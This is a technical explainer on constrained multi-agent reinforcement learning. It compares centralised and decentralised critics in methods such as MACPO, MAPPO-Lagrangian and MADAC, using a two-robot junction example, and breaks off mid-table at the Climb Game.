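# Centralised and decentralised value functions in constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning

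## What is a constrained team problem, and what does a critic do in it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. The constrained version adds a cost, which counts events the designer wants to keep rare, such as collisions, and a budget, which limits the expected total cost. The team must earn as much reward as it can within the budget. Warehouse robots, groups of drones and traffic signals are typical applications.

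Most methods in this field train the agents with a critic, a learned function that predicts future reward or cost. A centralised critic takes information about all the agents as input, while a decentralised critic takes only what one agent has observed. The choice affects how well a team can learn to stay within its budget and how much training it needs.

Suppose two delivery robots approach a junction from different roads, and each chooses Go or Wait. The team earns a reward of 1 for each robot that goes, but if both go, they collide and the team incurs a cost of 1. The budget allows an average cost of 0.1 per crossing, or one collision in ten crossings. If each robot decides by a fair coin toss, the team earns an average of 1 per crossing and collides in a quarter of crossings, well over budget. If one robot always goes and the other goes one time in ten, the team earns an average of 1.1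 and uses exactly the full budget.

Going is harmless if the other robot waits, so whether either robot's behaviour is safe depends on what the other does. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other.

### The formal problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov game. In the cooperative form that Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, use, the system is at each time $t$ in a global state $s_t$, a full description of every agent and the environment. Each agent $i$ picks an action, and the actions together make up the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The team then receives a shared reward $r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, and the system moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and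 $\mathbf{a}_t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected totals are

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is to maximise $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$, where $d$ is the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less.

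Discounting is a poor fit for a safety limit because it makes later violations count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 50 counts for about 0.6 of a collision at the start. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) therefore discounts the reward but sums the cost without discounting, so its budget limits the total cost.

Real agents rarely know the global state. Suppose a wall at the junction hides each road from the other. Each robot then has only its own observation, such as a camera image, and its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The history matters because the other robot's headlights may have been visible briefly before disappearing. A constrained decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (constrained Dec-POMDP) models this case. It keeps the states, rewards, costs and budget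 of the Markov game, and adds a rule for what each agent observes in each state.

The team's policy is then usually factorised: each agent draws its action independently, given its own information. For histories $h_i$ this reads

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Because the two robots act independently, they cannot base their choices on a shared coin toss. During training they can adopt the rule that one always goes and the other mostly waits, but they cannot decide at the junction whose turn it is unless they can exchange messages.

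### What the limit demands, and of whom

A budget on the expected total cost allows violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, and the expected total is among the most popular. Others limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1.

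These demands differ a great deal in practice. A limit of one expected collision per day allows one collision every day or ten collisions every tenth day. However, limiting the expected number of unsafe events also limits the probability of having at least one, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. A budget of 0.1 on the undiscounted collision count therefore keeps the chance of any collision at or below 10%.

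*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) points out that when a constraint must hold at every step, there are some states from which no joint policy can stay safe, even though the constraint has not yet been violated. Two robots at full speed a metre from the junction are in such a state. The paper also stresses that under a shared constraint, each agent's update changes what the others can safely do. If one robot learns to go more often, the other has fewer chances to go safely.

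A second distinction is which agent each cost is assigned to. Gu and colleagues give every agent its own cost functions and limits, and an agent's cost at a given step depends only on the state and that agent's action. Other agents can add to it only by changing the next state. They give the example of a car that runs a red light and causes traffic that endangers others a little later. The junction does not fit this form well, since the collision depends on both actions at once. One would have to record the crash in the next state and apply the cost there.

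The alternative is a single cost for the team. Zheng and colleagues define it directly on the joint action, while Shmueli and Shperberg take the mean of the agents' individual costs, as do Patel and Truong (2026) in *Co2PO*. A mean can hide a bad case. If one robot in a fleet of ten has ten collisions and the others have none, the mean cost is 1, the same as if every robot had collided once. Individual limits would detect the robot with ten collisions. But individual costs are hard to define for an event that involves two agents jointly. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that many safety constraints, including collision avoidance, do not split into a sum of one-agent costs.

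### Actor, critic and advantage

The actor is the policy that an agent runs, usually a neural network that maps observations to a probability for each action. The critic is a separate network that predicts how much reward or cost will follow if the team keeps its current policies. Training uses the critic's predictions to evaluate the actor's choices. The agent does not need the critic after training, because only the actor chooses actions. Constrained methods often train two critics, one for reward and one for cost.

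The critic grades a joint action by its advantage. $V(s)$ is the expected total future reward or cost from state $s$, and $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected total if the agents first take joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The advantage, $A(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - V(s)$, is how much more reward or cost the action leads to than the policy's average. A positive reward advantage is a reason to take the action more often, and a positive cost advantage is a reason to take it less often.

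Critics commonly learn by temporal-difference learning, which compares a prediction with what happened one step later. For a cost critic $V_C$ the error and the correction are

$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t), \qquad V_C(s_t) \leftarrow V_C(s_t) + \alpha\, \delta_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. Suppose each robot goes with probability one half, so that the true expected cost at the junction is 0.25, and suppose the critic currently predicts 0.20. Both robots go and collide, and the episode ends. The error is $1 + 0 - 0.20 = 0.80$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the prediction rises to 0.28. Had there been no collision, it would have fallen to 0.18. Collisions happen in a quarter of crossings, so from 0.20 the average change is $+0.005$, and over many crossings the prediction drifts towards 0.25.

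The same rule carries the prediction back to earlier moments. Suppose the critic predicts 0.10 for the point five metres before the junction, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The next time the robots pass that point, they incur no cost, but the following state now has a predicted cost of 0.28. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.28 - 0.10 = 0.152$, so the earlier prediction rises to about 0.115, even though no collision has happened on the approach to the junction.

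The error $\delta_t$ also estimates the advantage. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) give the corresponding formula for reward, $r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$, in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the crossing example above, the cost advantage of both agents going was about 0.80. A reward critic that predicted 1 would give the same event a reward advantage of $2 - 1 = 1$.

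### The price of a violation

The actor now has two grades that pull in opposite directions. The Lagrangian combines them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ acts as a price on cost. Training raises $\mathcal{L}$ by changing the policy and, in alternation, adjusts the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]_+,$$

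where $\eta$ is a step size and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The price rises while the team exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below. The actor learns from the combined advantage $A_R - \lambda A_C$. With the numbers above, a price of 0.5 gives $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and training makes Go more likely. A price of 1.35 gives $1 - 1.08 = -0.08$, and training makes it less likely.

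Both robots start by always going, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$. Each update adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.45$, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.45, 0.90 and 1.35. A joint crossing is worth $2 - \lambda$ and a solo crossing is worth 1, so once $\lambda$ passes 1, it is better for one robot to wait. The cost then drops to zero, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 per update until both go again. If the robots always switched immediately to the better option, they would settle into a ten-update cycle in which both go during only one update, giving an average cost of exactly 0.1. Real actors change gradually, but with this method the budget typically holds on average while individual rounds break it.

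The weight on cost can easily be wrong for long stretches. Shmueli and Shperberg tested this in simulated StarCraft battles, with a cost for each unit lost. When cost was weighted five times as heavily as reward, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. On a simulated robot that incurs cost while it exceeds a speed limit, the learned weight rose too slowly to meet a tight cost budget. Updating the weight with a step ten times larger met the budget but reduced reward. They also note that with factorised policies, even the best weight may not lead to the best policy within the budget.

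A budget of zero causes a different problem. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, observe that the total violation is never negative, so with $d = 0$ the multiplier can never fall. The actor's updates grow with it, and training becomes unstable. Their method uses no multiplier. It searches for the smallest upper bound on the task objective that the agents can meet without violating safety.

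### Four things that "centralised" can mean

Writers use the word "centralised" for at least four separate design choices, and a method can be centralised in one and decentralised in the rest.

Most of the literature concerns what the critic takes as input. Lyu and colleagues distinguish critics that take an agent's own history, the joint history, the state, or history plus state. Kushwaha and colleagues describe methods for large networks in which each agent coordinates only with its κ-hop neighbourhood, the agents it can reach in at most κ links.

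| Critic | Input | Value function | At the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | One agent's observations and actions so far | $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ | One robot's camera record |
| Joint history | All agents' observations and actions so far | $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ | Both camera records |
| State | The true global state | $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ | Both robots' true positions and speeds |
| History plus state | Joint history and global state | $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ | Both camera records and the true positions |
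| Neighbourhood | Information from agents within κ links | $Q_i(h_{N_i}, a_{N_i})$ | In a street of junctions, the robots here and at the next one |

If the other robot is out of view and goes half the time, a cost critic that receives only its own robot's history predicts 0.5 for Go. A critic that also receives the other robot's action predicts 1 or 0, depending on that action. A critic can be centralised without being state-based, because the agents' combined information may not determine the true state. For example, *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trains a network of centres to redistribute stock, using a centralised critic that receives all the centres' observations and the shipments between them, but not hidden simulator variables such as the severity of the episode or the day on which a shipment will arrive.

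The actor need not take the same input as the critic. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the dominant approach for cooperative teams, the critic may use the global state and all agents' actions during training, while each actor uses only local information and any messages the design allows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a design principle rather than an algorithm, because methods with quite different critics follow it. A fully centralised policy treats the team as one agent that chooses the joint action. Centralised training is easy to confuse with a centralised policy. Kushwaha and colleagues present MACPO, Gu and colleagues' constrained trust-region method, as an example of a central controller with a joint policy, although its formulation gives each agent its own policy.

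A team constraint needs one shared multiplier, and per-agent constraints need one each. Updating a shared multiplier requires totalling the team's cost, which takes only a count of violations and no knowledge of the state. Zheng and colleagues combine a shared multiplier with a cost critic for each agent, and add a central reward critic and a central cost critic during training.

Training may or may not happen in one place. A simulator that exposes the whole state makes central training easy, and Lyu and colleagues recommend decentralised critics by default where no such simulator exists. Agents can still reach a common critic without a central trainer. *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025) proves that when agents update their critic parameters individually, the parameters converge almost surely to the same values. The proof covers critics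 for reward, without a safety budget.

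## How do the standard safe methods use the global state?

Gu and colleagues introduced Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2021, and the two algorithms set the pattern for much of the later work on safe multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023) is the journal version. MACPO tries to keep every update within the cost limits, while MAPPO-Lagrangian penalises cost through Lagrange multipliers. Both give the global state to the critics during training and only local observations to the actors.

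The team has one reward critic, $V(s)$, which predicts the shared future reward from the global state. Each agent also has a critic for each of its costs, and these critics take the global state too. If two robots each have a collision cost and a battery cost, training uses one reward critic and four cost critics.

None of these critics takes actions as input. The algorithm uses generalised advantage estimation, which combines the temporal-difference errors of several successive steps into an advantage estimate. Because the critic receives the whole state, its prediction can reflect a danger that one agent cannot see. If a wall hides robot B from robot A, the cost critic can still predict a high cost when B is close, before A chooses an action.

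### Updating one agent at a time

A team may not benefit when several agents change their behaviour at once, even if each change would help on its own. Suppose the team earns 1 if exactly one robot crosses, and both robots are waiting. Either robot could earn the team that reward by crossing alone, but if both cross, the team earns nothing. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore update the agents one after another, in random order, and each agent's update accounts for the changes that earlier agents have made.

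The justification is an identity, the multi-agent advantage decomposition:

$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A^j(s, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, a_j).$$

The $j$-th term is the expected gain from agent $j$'s action, given the actions of the agents before it, while the agents after it still follow their old policies. The identity holds for any reward function because the intermediate expectations cancel when the terms are added.

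The same arithmetic applies to a cost. When each robot goes with probability one half, the expected collision cost is 0.25. If the first robot goes, the expected cost rises to 0.5, so its advantage is 0.25. If the second robot then goes too, the cost rises to 1, so its advantage is 0.5. The two advantages sum to 0.75, the cost advantage of the joint action, and the second is larger only because of the order in which the robots are counted.

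For reward, each agent can get a term of zero by keeping its old policy. If every agent does at least that well, the sum of these terms is at least zero. Together with a penalty on large policy changes, this proves that the team's expected reward never falls from one idealised update to the next.

In practice, all agents learn from the same batch of data, and both algorithms reweight the reward advantages after each agent's update. After robot A's probability of going rises from 0.5 to 0.6, samples in which A went are weighted by 1.2 and samples in which it waited are weighted by 0.8. Robot B therefore learns from reward advantages that reflect A's new behaviour. Neither algorithm reweights the cost advantages this way.

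### The bound on cost

MACPO has to predict the cost of a new policy from data that the old one produced. Let $\pi$ be the old joint policy and $\pi'$ the new one. Agent $i$'s surrogate cost is

$$L_C^i(\pi'_i) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi,\; a_i \sim \pi'_i}\big[A_C^i(s, a_i)\big],$$

where $\rho_\pi$ weights each state by how often, and how early, the old team visits it. $A_C^i(s, a_i)$ is the cost advantage of agent $i$'s own action, averaged over what the other agents would do under their old policies. The surrogate therefore estimates how the agent's cost would change if it alone acted differently in the states the team already visits.

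Gu and colleagues then give this bound:

$$J_C^i(\pi') \;\le\; J_C^i(\pi) + L_C^i(\pi'_i) + \nu^i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_h, \pi'_h), \qquad \nu^i = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a_i} |A_C^i(s,a_i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the current cost and the second is the predicted change. The third is an allowance for error, based on the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over all states. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a robot switches from going half the time to going 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If it switches to 90%, the divergence is about 0.51, so a change four times as large needs an allowance 25 times as large.

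Every agent appears in the third term because every agent influences which states come next. Suppose robot A keeps its policy but robot B starts to reach the junction earlier. A now meets situations that were rare in the old data, and the surrogate gives them too little weight. If every agent changes its policy only slightly, the old data remain representative. The factor $\nu^i$ grows steeply as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because a small change in behaviour then has more time to affect which states the team reaches.

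In the idealised algorithm, each agent looks for the policy that maximises the reward term minus a KL penalty while keeping the bound within its own limit. The algorithm also caps how far each agent may move, so that its change cannot push another agent over a limit. To set this cap, it divides the slack under each other agent's limit by that agent's $\nu$ and takes the smallest result. An agent close to its limit therefore restricts how far all the others can move. The argument requires the team to start within its limits, but the experiments began with unsafe policies.

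### Why the bound fails for interacting agents

The proof of the cost bound has a gap. It applies a single-agent theorem by treating the team as one agent. The theorem requires the cost advantage of the joint action, $A_C^i(s, \mathbf{a})$, but the proof uses the advantage of agent $i$'s own action, $A_C^i(s, a_i)$. The two advantages differ whenever another agent's action affects agent $i$'s future cost.

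The bound fails in a simple case. Robot A has broken down in a junction and can only wait. Robot B can drive into it, and a crash gives A a cost of 1 at the next step. Because A has only one action, its own-action advantage is always zero, so both its surrogate and $\nu$ are zero. The bound therefore implies that A's expected cost cannot rise, whatever B does, but it rises fivefold if B's probability of driving in goes from 0.1 to 0.5.

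The example records the crash in the next state because the paper's costs may depend only on the state and the agent's own action. Even so, the own-action advantage omits the joint effect of both robots changing. When each robot goes half the time, Go has an own-action cost advantage of 0.25 for each robot. The two advantages sum to 0.5, but the true cost advantage of both robots going is 0.75.

Suppose the robots share a budget of 0.27 collisions per crossing and currently cause 0.25. If one robot raises its probability of going from 0.5 to 0.54, the expected cost rises to exactly 0.27. Each robot's surrogate permits that change, but if both make it, the expected cost is $0.54^2 \approx 0.292$, which is over budget. The joint update is therefore unsafe, even though the excess can be measured and corrected in the next round of training.

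Using the joint cost advantage would close the gap in the proof. The decomposition could then divide this advantage among the agents in sequence, as it does for reward, and the second robot's update would account for the slack the first had already used. The proof that reward never falls has no such gap because it uses the joint advantage throughout.

### From the theorem to working algorithms

Even with a corrected bound, the practical algorithms would not inherit the guarantee automatically, because they depart from the idealised one in several ways.

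| | Idealised algorithm | MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's input | Global state | The agent's own observation |
| Values and advantages | Exact | Estimates from neural networks and samples |
| Limit on policy change | Largest KL divergence over all states | Average divergence (MACPO) or clipping (MAPPO-Lagrangian) |
| Policy update | Exact solution | Approximate steps |
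| Starting policy | Within every limit | May be unsafe |

A bound of this type can still hold when agents act on observations instead of the full state. If the state determines what an agent observes and the agent has no memory, its policy still assigns fixed action probabilities to each state. But an agent with memory can act differently in the same state depending on what it observed earlier, and a critic that receives only the state cannot distinguish those cases.

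MACPO simplifies each update by approximating the reward and cost as linear in the actor's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. It solves the approximate problem to get a step, then shortens the step until the reward improves and the constraints hold on the sampled data. If the approximation yields no acceptable policy, MACPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward.

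The steps are far too large for the bound to guarantee safety. In the simulated-robot experiments, Gu and colleagues allowed an average divergence of 0.0065 per agent and used $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ equal to 39,600. If a single action can change the expected cost by 1, the bound's allowance for one agent's update is about 257, while the cost limits on those tasks were between 0.2 and 5. MACPO's safety in practice therefore depends on small steps, repeated measurement and recovery.

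MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler than MACPO and avoids its second-order calculations, which take a lot of computation for large networks. It applies the clipped update of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to the combined advantage, $A_R - \lambda A_C$. Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than 20% from its old value in a single update. Each agent has a multiplier for each of its costs, and the algorithm adjusts the actor and multipliers together over five gradient steps. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five steps can be too few early in training.

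### What the original experiments showed

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, to test the two methods. Each task divides a robot's joints among several agents. In "Ant 2x4", for example, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. The robot has to move forward without coming too close to an obstacle.

In the Ant and ManyAgent Ant tasks, the robot walks along a corridor 9 or 10 metres wide. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step when its torso is within 1.8 metres of a wall or the robot has fallen over. In the HalfCheetah tasks, a two-legged runner incurs a cost when it comes within 9 metres of a moving obstacle. The cost limits were 0.2 for Ant, 1 for ManyAgent Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah.

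The comparison covered nine tasks, with two to six agents and five random seeds each. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought the cost close to zero on every task, even from unsafe starting policies. Three methods without cost constraints (IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO) broke the limits by wide margins. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, and it outperformed unconstrained MAPPO on the Ant tasks. Neither safe method exceeded HAPPO's reward on any task. On HalfCheetah, both safe methods left most of the cost budget of 5 unused.

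These results show that constrained training worked on the benchmark, but they do not isolate the benefit of the global state, because IPPO, which trains each agent independently, also ignores cost. A fair test would train the same constrained method twice, giving the cost critics the global state in one run and only local observations in the other.

The benchmark's cost also differs from the theory's definition. The agents move different joints of one shared body, and the cost depends on where the torso is after they have all moved, so no single agent's action determines it. Good results on these tasks are evidence that the practical method can handle some joint costs, despite the gap in the proof.

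### Why reward and cost have separate critics

A Lagrangian method could train a single critic on the penalised reward, $r - \lambda c$, but $\lambda$ changes throughout training, and each change alters the critic's target.

Suppose a robot can take a detour worth 0.7 or continue to the junction, where the expected reward is 1 and the expected cost is 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the junction is worth $1 - 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.875$, so the robot should continue. If $\lambda$ rises to 1.35, the junction is worth only 0.6625 and the detour is better. A single critic trained at the old price still predicts 0.875 and needs new data to correct itself. With separate critics, the algorithm recalculates the value at once:

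$$V_\lambda(s) = V_R(s) - \lambda V_C(s).$$

Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, quantified the benefit of separate critics for reward and cost. If a critic does not receive the multiplier $\lambda$ as an input, changes in $\lambda$ act as noise in its reward. For a single constraint, their result implies that separate critics can reduce the mean squared temporal-difference error by up to $\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]$. If $\lambda$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost is 1 in a quarter of steps and 0 otherwise, the possible reduction is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. Some error remains with separate critics because a change in the multiplier also changes the agents' policies, and both critics then have to adapt.

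Tabas and colleagues compared separate critics with a single critic in a simulation of two agents, each trying to reach its own landmark. The landmarks lay outside the region that was safe for the pair, so the agents could not both reach them without violating the constraint. Over five training runs, agents with separate critics followed safer policies throughout training than agents with a single critic.

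Each agent's reward critic took only that agent's state as input, because the reward depended on nothing else. The cost critic took the joint state, because the constraint depended on both agents' positions. Separate critics thus make it possible to centralise only the part of the problem that depends on the joint state.

In the same paper, Tabas and colleagues identify a weakness in the usual penalty. Some systems measure safety with a quantity that is positive when the limit is broken and negative when there is room to spare. If the penalty uses that quantity directly, a wide safety margin at one moment can cancel a violation at another. They replace it with a signal that is 1 when a violation exceeds a chosen size and 0 otherwise, minus the tolerated probability. This limits the probability of a violation at a given step, with more weight on early steps. A cost that counts unsafe steps,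 as in the junction example, already has this form if the budget is scaled accordingly.

### How later methods changed the cost critic

The first direct successor left the critics alone and changed the actor's update. In 2023, Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, introduced MAFOCOPS, which avoids MACPO's second-order calculations. It first works out an ideal new policy for each agent,

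$$\pi'_i(a_i \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A_R - \nu A_C}{\tau}\right),$$

and then trains the actor to approximate it. Here $\nu$ is a price on cost, not the constant in MACPO's bound, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the policy may change. At the junction, Go has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.25, and Wait has the opposite values. With $\tau = 1$ and a price of 1, the probability of going rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. At a price of 3, it falls to about 0.38.

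Zhao and colleagues tested MAFOCOPS on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo with much looser limits than the original experiments, such as 50 instead of 0.2 for most Ant tasks. All three safe methods met the limits, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. It also trained 9% to 58% faster than MACPO, depending on the task. With eight agents controlling one joint each of the Ant robot, MACPO processed 73 simulation steps per second and MAFOCOPS processed 115. The derivation of MAFOCOPS repeats MACPO's substitution of the own-action cost advantage for the joint one, so it has the same gap. Even if the derivation is accepted, the worst-case violation it allows grows with the number of agents.

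A more substantial change is to give the cost critic the joint action. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) does this for two vehicles, a leader and a follower, each with a reward critic $Q_i(s, a_1, a_2)$ and a cost critic $G_i(s, a_1, a_2)$. The cost critic can represent a collision directly because it receives both actions.

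The leader chooses its action first, and the follower sees that action before choosing its own. During training, the leader's update includes the follower's expected reaction. For example, if the follower would brake when the leader accelerates, the leader's cost estimate for accelerating accounts for that braking.

With continuous steering or throttle control, the method had a slightly higher safety rate than MACPO at a simulated intersection, with similar reward. On a racetrack, it earned several times as much reward as the methods it was compared with, which included MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. However, its follower also received the leader's action while driving, and Zheng and Gu attribute the racetrack result to the follower's quicker reactions. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the joint-action critic alone.

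MADAC, short for Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic, replaces the expected total cost altogether. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* introduced it in 2024 for systems that must stay safe at every step. Its safety critic predicts the worst moment ahead. Let $h(s)$ be non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safety value of a joint policy is

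$$V_h(s) = \min_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma_h^{\,t+1} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the value is non-negative, the team stays safe from that state onwards under that policy. One violation makes it negative, however many safe steps follow. The theory assumes that the system moves deterministically and that the safety value is exact. The practical algorithm uses a learned approximation.

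Each agent learns a safety policy and a task policy. The safety policy is trained only to keep the team safe. The task policy is trained to earn reward, but it can only take actions from which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. Agents update in sequence, as in MACPO, but here each agent evaluates safety against the new policies of the agents before it. If ten agents have five actions each, a sequential update checks 50 options per state, whereas a search over all joint actions would check almost 10 million.

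With exact values, the procedure converges to a point where no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy. A better combination of policies may still exist, but reaching it would require at least two agents to change together.

### Their role as baselines in 2026

By 2026, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian were mainly baselines for newer methods, and their results depended heavily on the task. Patel and Truong compared both with a new method, Co2PO, on simulated robots with speed limits. The best reward at any checkpoint that met the cost budget averaged 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 738 for MACPO and 1,709 for Co2PO. The highest cost during training averaged 2, 79 and 231 respectively, so Co2PO achieved its higher reward partly with more violations early in training.

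Zheng and colleagues tested two baselines, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, on a transport task with a shared constraint, and both did badly. With one obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian reached the goal within the constraint in 7.0% of trials and MACPO in none, compared with 8.8% for unconstrained MAPPO. With three obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian's rate fell to 2.2%.

Papers can also implement the same method in rather different ways. For their StarCraft tests, Shmueli and Shperberg gave MACPO one layer of 128 units instead of the default two layers of 512, and trained it for 10 million steps instead of 100 million. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) ran MAPPO-Lagrangian with a graph neural network, which processes agents and their connections, and with several learning rates for the multiplier. A new method's lead over either baseline can therefore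 reflect differences in network, training budget or multiplier settings, as well as in what the cost critic receives.

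## Does a critic that sees every agent lead to better-coordinated policies?

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning adopted the centralised critic from work on teams without cost limits. Two 2017 papers argued that it helps agents coordinate. Later analysis showed that, once the critics are accurate, a centralised critic gives each actor the same average update as a decentralised one, with at least as much noise. Any practical benefit must therefore come from how well the critic learns.

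### The early case for centralised critics

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic that takes every agent's observations and actions as input. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) simplifies this to one shared critic for cooperative teams, where all agents have the same reward.

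Their main argument was that agents who learn independently face a moving target. When robot B changes its policy, the same action by robot A starts to have different results, even though nothing in A's own observations has changed. If the critic's input includes all the actions, a change from policies $\pi$ to $\pi'$ makes no difference to what happens next:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi').$$

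This is correct, but it covers only the next state. A critic predicts the total over all later steps, which still depends on how the other agents will act, so its target also changes when their policies change.

Lowe and colleagues also showed how noise grows with team size. Suppose $N$ agents each choose between two actions by a fair coin toss, and the team earns a reward only if all of them choose the first. An estimate of the best direction of change, based on a single sample, is right with probability $0.5^N$. That is 25% for two agents and about 0.1% for ten. (The paper's version rewards any unanimous choice, but then the true gradient at the starting point is zero, so the result needs the narrower reward.)

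The other early method was COMA, introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017). Foerster and colleagues argued that independent critics make it hard to learn strategies that depend on several agents, and hard for an agent to estimate its own contribution to the team's reward. But they also warned that if every actor simply follows a centralised critic's temporal-difference error, the other agents' exploration makes the update very noisy, especially in large teams. COMA reduces this noise by comparing the critic's value for an agent's action with the average value over that agent's possible actions, while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

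According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, but many methods have adopted its centralised critic.

### The same update on average

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the intuition formally, and Lyu and colleagues extended the analysis in 2024. They compared the joint value $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, based on all agents' histories and actions, with the local value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, based on one agent's. Both predict the whole team's future reward, and they are related by

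$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big].$$

The local value is therefore the joint value averaged over everything the other agents might have observed and might do. Lyu and colleagues prove this with the Bellman equation, which sets a value equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The averaged joint value satisfies the local Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so it must be the local value.

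An actor learns by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to its parameters raises the expected reward fastest. With a centralised critic, agent $i$'s gradient is the average of $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The second factor is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and it depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. One can therefore average the critic's values over the other agents first:

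$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big]\,\nabla \log \pi_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i, a_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient with a decentralised critic. When the hidden robot at the junction goes half the time, a joint cost critic predicts 1 or 0 for Go, and a local critic predicts 0.5. The first robot cannot adapt its choice to a robot it cannot observe, so over many crossings the predictions of 1 and 0 change its policy by the same amount as a constant 0.5.

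The result assumes that both critics are exact for the current policies. The 2021 proof also cut histories to a fixed length and assumed that their frequencies had stopped changing. The 2024 version removes these last two restrictions.

The Climb Game, a standard test of coordination, shows why this matters. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and the team receives:

| | Agent 1: first | Agent 1: second | Agent 1: third |
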